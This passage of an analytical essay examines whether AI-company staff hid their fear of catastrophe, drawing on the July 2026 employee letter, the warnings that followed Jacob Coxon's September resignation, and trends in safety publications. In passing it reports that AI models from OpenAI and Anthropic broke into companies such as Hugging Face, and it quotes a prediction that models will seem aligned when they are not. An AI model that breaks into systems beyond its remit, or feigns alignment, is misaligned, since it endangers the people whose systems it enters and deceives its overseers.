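| Company | Share who signed | Staff according to LinkedIn | Signatures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These percentages are rough. Trask searched the website for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's headcount on LinkedIn. That headcount is self-reported, so it can include people who have left and miss anyone without a profile. The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because the list usually gives the employer only as "Google" and includes, for example, a security officer from Google Cloud, while the staff total appears to cover only DeepMind.

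The totals also include people who don't build AI systems, such as recruiters and salespeople, some of whom signed. If only half of each company's staff did technical work and every signature came from that half, the shares would double to about 20%, 7% and 4%, which are still small minorities.

The 350 signatures would reassure an OpenAI employee who had thought she was almost alone, but one who had assumed that a third of her colleagues shared her worry might take the 3.3% who signed as a sign that she had overestimated, even though many who agreed with her might not have signed. Mowshowitz points out that a much higher share of the companies' best-known people signed, and colleagues probably learned more from those names than from the percentages.

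### What an anonymous signature makes known

The copied list gives each anonymous signer's employer, as in "Anonymous — Meta". Readers who trust whoever checked the signatures learn that one more person at that company supports the text. Each such entry adds to the total and can reassure someone who only wants to know that others agree.

But a worried employee cannot ask an anonymous signer for advice or support, or tell whether that person is a senior scientist, a new recruit or the colleague at the next desk. The signer also won't share the blame if managers object to those who signed openly. In a threshold model, an anonymous signature may count towards the number of people who agree, but not towards the number willing to support her openly.

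The list also includes a well-known OpenAI employee as "Roon", the name he uses online. He said that he had signed with his real name but that the people running the statement thought the pseudonym was "cooler". The pseudonym is more informative than an anonymous signature because readers who know Roon's posts could judge whether his signing was a surprise.

Almost a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous, even though the statement was mild and many executives supported it. They may have signed before they knew that their company would endorse it. Some may have feared online abuse or difficulties with future employers, and others may value their privacy. Their anonymity suggests that speaking can have drawbacks even when an employer approves, but it does not show which drawbacks remained.

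### Signing alongside the chief executive

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did several of the company's co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. In 2024, by contrast, employees who spoke out were often criticising their companies or opposing their lobbying.

| Letter | Number of signers | Anonymous signers | Employers' position |
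|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 | 6, including 4 of the 5 current employees | Signers were criticising AI companies and asking them to change |
| Letter backing SB 1047, September 2024 | 113 to about 120 | Some | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed the bill |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | 267 | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

As opposition from employers fell, the number of signers rose about a hundredfold. This is consistent with that opposition having kept insiders quiet, but it is far from a clean test, because AI became much more capable between the letters, the companies grew, and the requests differed. The 2024 letter also needed only a few witnesses to make its point, whereas the 2026 statement needed many signers.

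The differences between companies in July 2026 fit the same explanation. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed. It was lower at Google DeepMind, and Stan does not list DeepMind's parent company among the official endorsers. But Anthropic may also attract people who are more worried to begin with. Mowshowitz described xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as "conspicuously missing", though its head of legal had signed the letter supporting SB 1047.

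When executives support a statement, employees' signatures are weaker evidence of private concern. A junior employee who sees the chief executive's name on the list can sign to appear loyal or responsible, and may feel awkward refusing. Companies also have a commercial reason to support rules that would slow their rivals as well as themselves. Employees who signed the 2024 letter took a risk, so their signatures are much stronger evidence of sincere concern than those of employees who agreed with their boss in 2026.

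However, an executive's signature can be more useful than a colleague's to someone deciding whether to speak. It makes the subject safer to raise at work, whatever the executive privately believes, as Altman's signature did in 2023. It is less helpful to someone who wants to criticise the company itself.

### Did the wording hide what signers believed?

In a clause-by-clause critique that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Soares said he was glad the statement existed but thought it understated the danger. The statement opens by saying that AI could create a much better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares said that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He said that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by saying that it could improve people's commutes.

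Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks" because a reader might think of AI systems that break out of tests and hack companies, while a signer might mean machines that multiply until they crush humanity. He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft and that Soares's version was better, but defended the compromise. He said the wording was ambiguous "on purpose" and that the word "stop" would have cost many signatures. People could also sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. He thought the statement was about as explicit as it could be without losing support.

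Both can be right, because they want the statement to serve different purposes. A long list of names helps to persuade a government that support is broad, and it means nervous employees don't have to sign alone. It does much less to correct mistaken beliefs about how worried colleagues are. If many signers privately fear extinction, vague wording could even sustain pluralistic ignorance, since each might assume the others signed for milder reasons.

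Soares did not survey the signers, though, and those who explained their views differed widely. Gao wrote that "to survive" people had to coordinate to slow the race. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Their colleague Vie McCoy signed but said "I'm not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The wording may have understated Gao's view, but probably not McCoy's.

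The statement changed what some outside observers believed about insiders. Mowshowitz called it strong evidence that support for avoiding catastrophe was greater than "we thought", and Kokotajlo, who had helped organise the 2024 letter, became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI. Nanda, who had doubted that even 50 employees would call for a complete stop, signed this much weaker request and was pleased to see "consensus across labs". On the first day, only 70 of the 1,134 signers left a public comment on the website. For most of the others, a colleague could not tell from the list whether they feared extinction.

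## The wave of public warnings after a September 2026 resignation

The employees who signed the July letter did not mention extinction. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within a day, several people who still worked at Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly backed him, at least in part. To many outsiders, researchers seemed to be breaking their silence, so the episode is a useful test of whether they had kept quiet because they misjudged one another's views.

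### The order of events

Some of OpenAI's leaders had voiced doubts before Coxon did. In July, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). On 6 September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "Intelligence from Beyond". In it he urged the whole industry to slow down, and the same day OpenAI released a report emphasising faster research (Financial News, *OpenAI at odds*, 2026). Pachocki thought people would need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI, but found the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 8 September Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wondered publicly "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Coxon posted a few hours later (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*,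 2026).

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

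Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces many of the posts that followed, most of them with their times:

| Time after Coxon's post | Who | Position | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 23 minutes | Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Coxon is correct; the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10% |
| Same evening | Samuel Marks | Leads a safety team at Anthropic | AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, perhaps within a few years |
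| 4 hours 38 minutes | Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Unsure about literal extinction, but the pace is "frankly terrifying" |
| 16 hours 11 minutes | Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic; previously at Google DeepMind | This is "a common sentiment amongst my peers" |
| 21 hours 20 minutes | Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | He and his colleagues are scared, and this is not marketing |
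| Next day | Paul Christiano | Joined OpenAI's board and safety committee that day | There is a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term |
| Within two days | Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |

Five of the seven were current employees. A sixth, Christiano, was joining the board of a company whose technology he was warning about.

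Not all of them fully agreed with Coxon. Hubinger accepted his account of what people believe but said that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. Wolfe would not estimate the probability of extinction, yet Zeteo's headline included him among experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon". Readers who only counted names would have overestimated how closely the speakers agreed.

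### Private fear and public phrasing

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but said, "I hear the same people express fear privately". Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that outsiders cannot verify this. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) offers some independent support, as its writers had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and thought they sounded "increasingly spooked".

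If Coxon is right, senior people were doing something close to preference falsification when they talked to journalists, but they were not hiding their fear from colleagues, because a relatively junior researcher had heard it. Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common expressions inside the labs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. An employee who hears such language every day is unlikely to think that everyone else is calm.

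It's unclear how much the executives were softening their views in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In February 2026 he told the New York Times that something would probably go wrong with someone's AI system, adding, "Hopefully not ours". He would seem much less worried to someone who had read only the second interview. But both remarks were public, so an executive's tone can vary a good deal even when the executive isn't hiding anything.

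Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This could be news to junior employees who know their company's leaders mainly through interviews, and it is probably the remark most likely to have corrected a mistaken belief inside the companies. But Marks gave no figures, and seniority made little difference to concern among the published researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

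### The shares Coxon gave up

Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, where employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest. He therefore gave up all of his equity, as he told Axios' *Scoop*. According to Nolan, the company was reportedly hoping to go public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited until November, posted the same thread and kept the shares.

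This loss, like the risk the 2024 signers took, makes his sincerity easier to believe. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry, but he could hardly expect to help that interest by accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, which suggests he was not seeking a better job at a rival.

But the sacrifice is evidence only of Coxon's own beliefs, not of whether his superiors were frightened. He did not claim to have uncovered any wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. He mainly disclosed other people's opinions, so the replies from Hubinger and Marks mattered more than they would have if he had leaked a document.

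### Was it a cascade?

The order of the posts fits the threshold model of a cascade well. Coxon, who spoke first, no longer had a job to lose. Hubinger, who spoke second, was a prominent leader in safety research, and the less prominent technical staff came later. Wolfe was responding to Hubinger's post, not Coxon's, so at least one person seems to have spoken because Hubinger did. By the time Wang posted, Hubinger's remark had been public for almost 15 hours, long enough for colleagues to see whether it had got him into trouble.

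Other parts of the sequence fit less well. Pachocki and Clark had already spoken, so Coxon was not the first. Christiano must have agreed to join OpenAI's board before Coxon posted, and he might well have explained his reasons that week anyway. Thomas was answering a member of the public rather than joining a colleague.

People can also speak in quick succession because they are reacting to the same events. Coxon told *WIRED* that incidents such as July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had helped spur him to speak out, according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Everyone at the leading companies knew about those incidents. If they had frightened a dozen people enough to speak, a dozen warnings could have appeared within weeks without the speakers influencing one another. But a cascade, or at least a trigger, is needed to explain why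 so many appeared within a single day.

Earlier, roughly comparable resignations drew far less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg also writes that Coxon's resignation stood out partly because it had public support from Hubinger, Marks and their colleague Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

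In a threshold model, almost identical events can have very different results, so the contrast fits a cascade. But the circumstances had also changed. AI systems had broken into real companies, more than a thousand employees had signed the July letter, and the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and dates the shift in opinion to February and March 2026, the same period in which Sharma resigned.

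Lichtenberg's second explanation concerns the audience. In an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. This can happen with true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence of whether he was right. It is also weak evidence about AI researchers, because members of the public who come to believe in a danger after seeing it everywhere differ from people who believed in it all along and finally feel able to say so.

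If there was a cascade, it was of people saying that AI might kill everyone, which was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning as Coxon had. Coxon urged researchers at the labs to ask themselves whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". His colleagues repeated his description of the danger, and Wang added a plea to "look up", but none of the current employees in the table announced that they were leaving.

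### Learning about colleagues or learning that it was safe

These researchers' posts described their concern as shared, whereas pluralistic ignorance should have left some of them surprised that others agreed. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. Wang, who had worked at two of the companies, called the view common, and Thomas expected "a great many of my colleagues across the industry" to share his priorities. They could describe their colleagues' opinions within hours, so they had probably formed their impressions long before.

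Their impressions could still be wrong. Someone who works on safety mostly meets other people who work on safety, and may overestimate how worried the rest of the company is. Coxon's remark about OpenAI's staff suggests that many of them were less concerned than his headline claim implied. Worried employees who thought they were alone might also have been the least likely to post. The posts therefore show that some insiders already believed their concern was widely shared, but they don't rule out that those who said nothing misjudged how common it was.

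The episode could have taught such a person something, especially about staff at other companies, since an OpenAI employee publicly agreed with an Anthropic manager. Without a survey of what staff believed about each other before and after, there is no way to tell how many changed their minds.

There is better evidence that speaking had become safer. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the July letter, and OpenAI's own chief scientist had just asked the industry to slow down. When CNN asked Anthropic about the resignation, the company pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger clarified that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present AI has little chance of gaining such power. A company that answers journalists with an employee's post probably won't punish him for it. Even so, Marks and Wang both took care to say that they were speaking in a personal capacity, so they were still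 thinking about their employer.

Safety in numbers can't be the whole explanation, because speakers such as Hubinger and Christiano had discussed catastrophic risks from AI in public for years. In Granovetter's terms, their threshold was already zero. In September they gained an enormous audience, and Hubinger's post alone had 40 million views when Zeteo copied it.

Others had changed their minds in 2026, so they had not been concealing these opinions in 2025. Clark was asking a question "for the first time". Christiano had long believed that AI would advance gradually but now saw a risk of losing control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

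Thomas also wanted to be believed. Many members of the public thought that Coxon's claim about his colleagues had to be a stunt, and only those colleagues could contradict that. The colleagues themselves were not surprised by the claim. Axios described an online panic among millions who had just discovered that researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported a similar reaction among politicians. Neither reaction is evidence that insiders had misjudged one another.

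Zeteo asked the speakers, "what took you all so long?" Several of them had given the same warning before, but the people they told hadn't listened.

### The marketing objection

Coxon and Hubinger posted their warnings weeks before Anthropic hoped to go public. Critics repeated the complaint from 2023 that such warnings serve as advertising or as a bid for rules that favor the largest companies. The technology investor David Sacks had earlier called Anthropic's safety alerts a "sales pitch", according to The Daily Wire.

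Coxon has a good reply in his own case, because he lost his equity. Thomas still had shares when he wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked sarcastically whether he would still feel that way after the sale, and he gave up nothing by making the statement.

The warnings were also risky as advertising. Sacks, though still suspicious of Anthropic's motives, demanded that the share sale wait until someone had fully investigated Coxon's claims. Nolan points out that both companies will have to describe their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in their documents for investors. A company would probably not, as marketing, have a senior employee announce before a share sale that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence.

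Goedecke replies in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had been publishing papers on the danger since at least 2008, when there was no large AI industry to promote. Alexander (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* about today's company leaders, many of whom gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

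Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites AI Impacts' long-delayed 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Both figures are close to those from 2023, so concern in the field had evidently not faded. As with other such surveys, the respondents may not be representative of the field, but the academics among them did not stand to gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price.

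These replies make it very unlikely that the speakers were lying, but they are weaker evidence that the companies gain nothing. A firm can benefit from its employees' sincere fears, and may be more willing to let employees voice them when it does. If so, the warnings are a poor guide to how the firm would treat an employee whose sincere opinion hurt its business.

### Who was speaking

Goedecke explains in a footnote that this defence uses "AI researcher", "AI safetyist" and "rationalist" more or less interchangeably for anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone. That is a reasonable way to describe a community with a twenty-year history, but it makes the claim that AI researchers are worried true by definition.

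The speakers are also a self-selected group. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on safety, and Turner wrote that it was "literally my day job" to think about how to stop such a disaster. People who fear one are more likely to choose these jobs and to join a thread about it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower than Hubinger does, and some put it at effectively zero.

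Some of the warnings came from outside safety teams. Coxon had trained models, and Pachocki and Clark helped run OpenAI's research. Dan Selsam, a prominent capabilities researcher at OpenAI according to *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), also published a statement on the risks, predicting that "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." Warnings from these people are more informative than Hubinger's because they were less expected. But only a few such people spoke out, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagreed and saw no reason to post.

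### Security experts, the Pentagon and the companies

Some computer-security specialists focused on what had already happened. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the recent break-ins "have generally been security incidents", and that better security practices may be an easier place to start than alignment. He did not claim to know what future systems would do. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring about the present, warning that 10,000 AI agents working together could keep probing a network until they found a way in.

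Anthropic's explanation of its incidents had moved in the other direction. In July it described three break-ins by its Claude models as failures of operations more than of alignment. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic, which had since found a fourth break-in, put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both the security experts and the people who fear extinction can therefore cite the incidents, and an engineer may reasonably want to fix the test environment whatever she thinks AI will do in the next decade.

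The journalist Forlini (2026) made a related complaint, writing that Coxon had failed to tell a frightened public what to do. This is a fair criticism of the thread as a guide to policy, but it has little bearing on whether Coxon described his colleagues accurately.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning as "fear of data centers, fear of change" put into "one well-written tweet". Michael was not a neutral judge. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

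Anthropic issued no formal statement in the first days after the resignation. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". OpenAI did not answer reporters' questions about Coxon, but on 9 September its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Neither company denied Coxon's account of what its staff believed. Three weeks later, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not yet meaningfully done so.

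## Whether norms within the field changed, and why

By the end of September 2026, the heads of rival AI companies had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, and several of their employees had given odds of human extinction under their own names. Nine years earlier, a speaker at Asilomar had described a postdoc who hid an interest in AI safety from his professor. More people now voice concern publicly, but this may not reflect a change in norms. The number would also rise if more people in the field were worried, or if the field had grown.

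A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group may say and what consequences they will face for saying it. If the norm has changed, researchers who are no more worried than before should voice concern more often, face fewer penalties for it, expect more colleagues to agree, and find that others treat the subject as respectable work.

### How often researchers speak

The 2023 statement on extinction risk had at least 57 signers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the July 2026 letter had more than a thousand. The July letter was milder, but some employees have since made much stronger statements. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from 29 September 2026, describes video testimonials that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google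 DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, in August and before Jacob Coxon resigned, as putting the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at something like 40%.

Companies have also changed what they say. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers include such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what executives believe. But a manager would find it hard to criticize an employee for repeating what the company has told investors.

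The field has grown quickly too. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 10,736 papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2023 and 20,160 in 2025. If the number of researchers grew at a similar rate, public warnings would nearly double even if each researcher were no more likely to give one than before. A thousand signatures in 2026 is too large a jump for growth alone to explain, but to separate growth from a change in norms, we would need to know what share of researchers speak publicly about catastrophe, and nobody has measured that.

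### What speaking costs

In 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' letter, and Anthropic referred journalists to an employee's post about extinction. So the most obvious penalty for speaking out has shrunk, at least at those two companies.

Researchers who voice concern still face less visible disadvantages. Employees in the Palisade videos said that AI labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Even if nobody is fired, this can determine who gets promoted and whose team gets computing power. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he said that the safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

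Speaking up now also exposes researchers to public attacks, which were rare when few people outside the field were listening. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes how, after Coxon's resignation, many Twitter accounts began attacking former employees and others who warn about AI, accusing them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston says that industry insiders and political groups amplified the attacks, and that the arguments reached the White House. He runs a campaigning organisation and later signed a statement against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer, but the attacks are publicly visible. A researcher who fears such abuse gains little from learning that her colleagues agree with her, because the attackers are strangers.

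### The backlash of 2024 and 2025

The political climate had turned against such warnings well before Coxon's resignation. Governor Newsom vetoed California's safety bill in September 2024. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The following month, Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

OpenAI then released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter post introducing interviews for MIT Technology Review, quotes the reactions of two technology investors who had become White House advisers. David Sacks said "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction, "now effectively proven wrong".

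The interviewer talked to 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They were frustrated that people in power were pushing policy against what they wanted. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that AI policy "seems to be getting worse". Most expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and one said, "Thank God we have more time". None of this had made them less committed to the cause.

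These interviews show that politicians were listening less, not that researchers had become afraid to talk to each other. They are also a poor test of whether the backlash silenced anyone, because the interviewees were famous people with a long record of warning, who are the least likely to be intimidated. A young academic who decided in 2025 to leave the word "extinction" out of a grant application would not have been interviewed.

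Hinton thought the biggest change of the previous few years was that "people who are hard to dismiss" were now saying AI was dangerous. His example was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The two had recently been to China to explain the dangers to a member of the Politburo, and Hinton came away thinking that China's leaders understood these dangers much better, because many are engineers. This is one visitor's impression of a few officials, and it isn't evidence of what an ordinary Chinese researcher can say at work.

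A country's politics can also be a poor guide to how its companies handle safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded AI companies on safety and failed three: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Mistral came last, although the European Union leads in regulating AI.

### Whether researchers expect colleagues to agree

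This part of the norm matters most for pluralistic ignorance, and it has the least evidence. There is no later survey to compare with the 2022 survey of language-AI researchers.

The available evidence consists of people's descriptions of their own circles. Anthropic employees who posted in September 2026 called their fear common among their peers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in November that many researchers he knew believed Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People now say such things confidently, but they might have described their friends the same way in 2022 if a journalist had asked.

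### Safety as respectable work

The best data on norms are about published research. Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and used an AI model to identify those mainly about safety, defined as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
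|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

In 2025, safety papers outnumbered papers on AI ethics for the first time. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language conferences, where the reviewers are the colleagues whose scorn a worried researcher might once have feared. An AI model screened the papers, and a second model made the same choice in 98% of the initial decisions about which to keep and 85% of the decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. Silva criticizes the AI safety field, arguing that its growth has drawn attention away from racism and other present harms, and so has no motive to present it favorably.

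Respectable "safety" research need not have much to do with extinction, though. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. A company needs this work anyway to make a chatbot that does what customers ask and doesn't insult them. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the subjects most closely related to catastrophe: controlling AI systems that may be working against their makers, scheming or deception by models, testing for dangerous capabilities, and biological weapons.

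That figure probably exaggerates the gap. Someone may study alignment training because she fears extinction, but not say so in the abstract. Silva also notes that the safety community developed mostly outside universities, so much of its work never reaches these conferences. But if researchers felt entirely free to write about catastrophe, you would expect more than 28 such papers in six years.

Counts of accepted papers also leave out the rejected ones. Reviewers might be as hard on safety papers as they were in 2020 but receive many more of them. To find out whether reviewers had become more welcoming, you would have to compare acceptance rates for safety papers and other papers of similar quality. Similarly, to tell whether an interest in safety still counts against job candidates, you would need to know who applied as well as who was hired.

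### Statements, technology or incidents?

Safety papers nearly quadrupled the year after the May 2023 statement, and company staff eventually signed letters in large numbers. The statement may not have caused these changes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months before the statement and GPT-4 two months before it, and these systems could have caused both the statement and the later openness.

The statement may also have been a result of a norm that was already changing, rather than the cause of the change. More than 350 people had agreed to sign before the Center for AI Safety published it, so its publication can't have caused their willingness to speak.

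Each explanation makes somewhat different predictions:

| If researchers became more open because... | openness should have risen | and it should also |
|---|---|---|
| statements showed them they had company | soon after May 2023 | last through periods when AI disappoints |
| AI became more capable | from late 2022, before the statement | ease off when progress seems slow |
| AI systems caused real incidents | mostly after July 2026 | be strongest among people who know the details |
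| employers became more tolerant | when executives endorsed the warnings | differ from one company to another |

Some of the growth in safety research came too early for the statement to explain. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that the number of publications had been growing at an increasing rate since 2016, and attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning. In Silva's data, safety's share of papers grew by about 45% a year from 2020 to 2023, about 170% in 2024 and about 60% in 2025. Papers take months to write and review, so the timing of the 2024 jump is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the statement, all of which were released in late 2022 or the first half of 2023.

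The technology seems to explain the growth in safety papers better than the statement does, although the papers' subjects help only a little to separate the two. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, so something favoured safety in particular. If ChatGPT had only made researchers think harder about AI's harms in general, ethics should have grown as well. Silva found that safety research had moved towards attacking and constraining language models, and ChatGPT had just given researchers a famous one to attack. The statement could also have favoured safety, because it was about extinction and not discrimination, but if it had been the main cause, the subjects closest to extinction should have grown the most, and they barely appear.

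If openness simply followed AI's progress, people should have gone quiet during the lull of late 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed them. The 20 interviewees didn't, which fits a lasting change in the norm, but they had spoken out for years and had little reason to stop. It is too early to tell from the papers, because researchers wrote most of the 2025 ones before the disappointment set in. Any drop in openness would show up in 2026.

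The events of summer 2026 are even harder to disentangle. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week before employees published their letter. Mowshowitz wrote in August that many people had grown "far more alarmed" as they learned the details, and Reuters dates the wider public's alarm to the same incident. But the incidents did not start the warnings, since Amodei had said at Davos early in the year that AI was advancing too fast, and Sharma had resigned in February. The incidents probably did make many people more worried, which is a change in private concern rather than in what people feel free to say.

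Public attention followed a similar pattern in September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that it surged after Coxon's post and that the company heads' calls for a slowdown then increased it further. Within about a week, the public had heard from a junior researcher who had given up his shares and from the most powerful people in the industry. Nobody can now say how much each contributed to others' willingness to speak.

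A comparison could show whether a statement has any effect of its own. Suppose a researcher had surveyed AI scientists just before and after May 2023, and shown a random half of them the list of signers. If the share willing to discuss extinction at a seminar rose from 20% to 45% among those who saw the list, and from 20% to 40% among those who didn't, the list would account for 5 points of the rise and everything else for 20. The Saudi experiment on women's work had this design. Without random assignment, a researcher could compare university departments where many people had signed with similar ones where nobody had. Both kinds of department had ChatGPT, so it would be hard to attribute a gap that opened up between them to ChatGPT, although worried people may also cluster in the same departments.

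Either study would also have to record people's guesses about their colleagues' views, to show whether the statement worked by correcting those guesses. It is too late to run such a study for the 2023 statement, but the organisers of the next one could easily do it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". In 2023 the center had persuaded Anthropic's Amodei to sign an earlier statement alongside Hinton and Bengio. About 430 people had signed the new statement by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

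According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers' main charges are that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it has lobbied to weaken safety bills, and that in February it dropped its promises to pause on its own if its systems became too dangerous. Anthropic defended dropping these promises by arguing that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while others carried on (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

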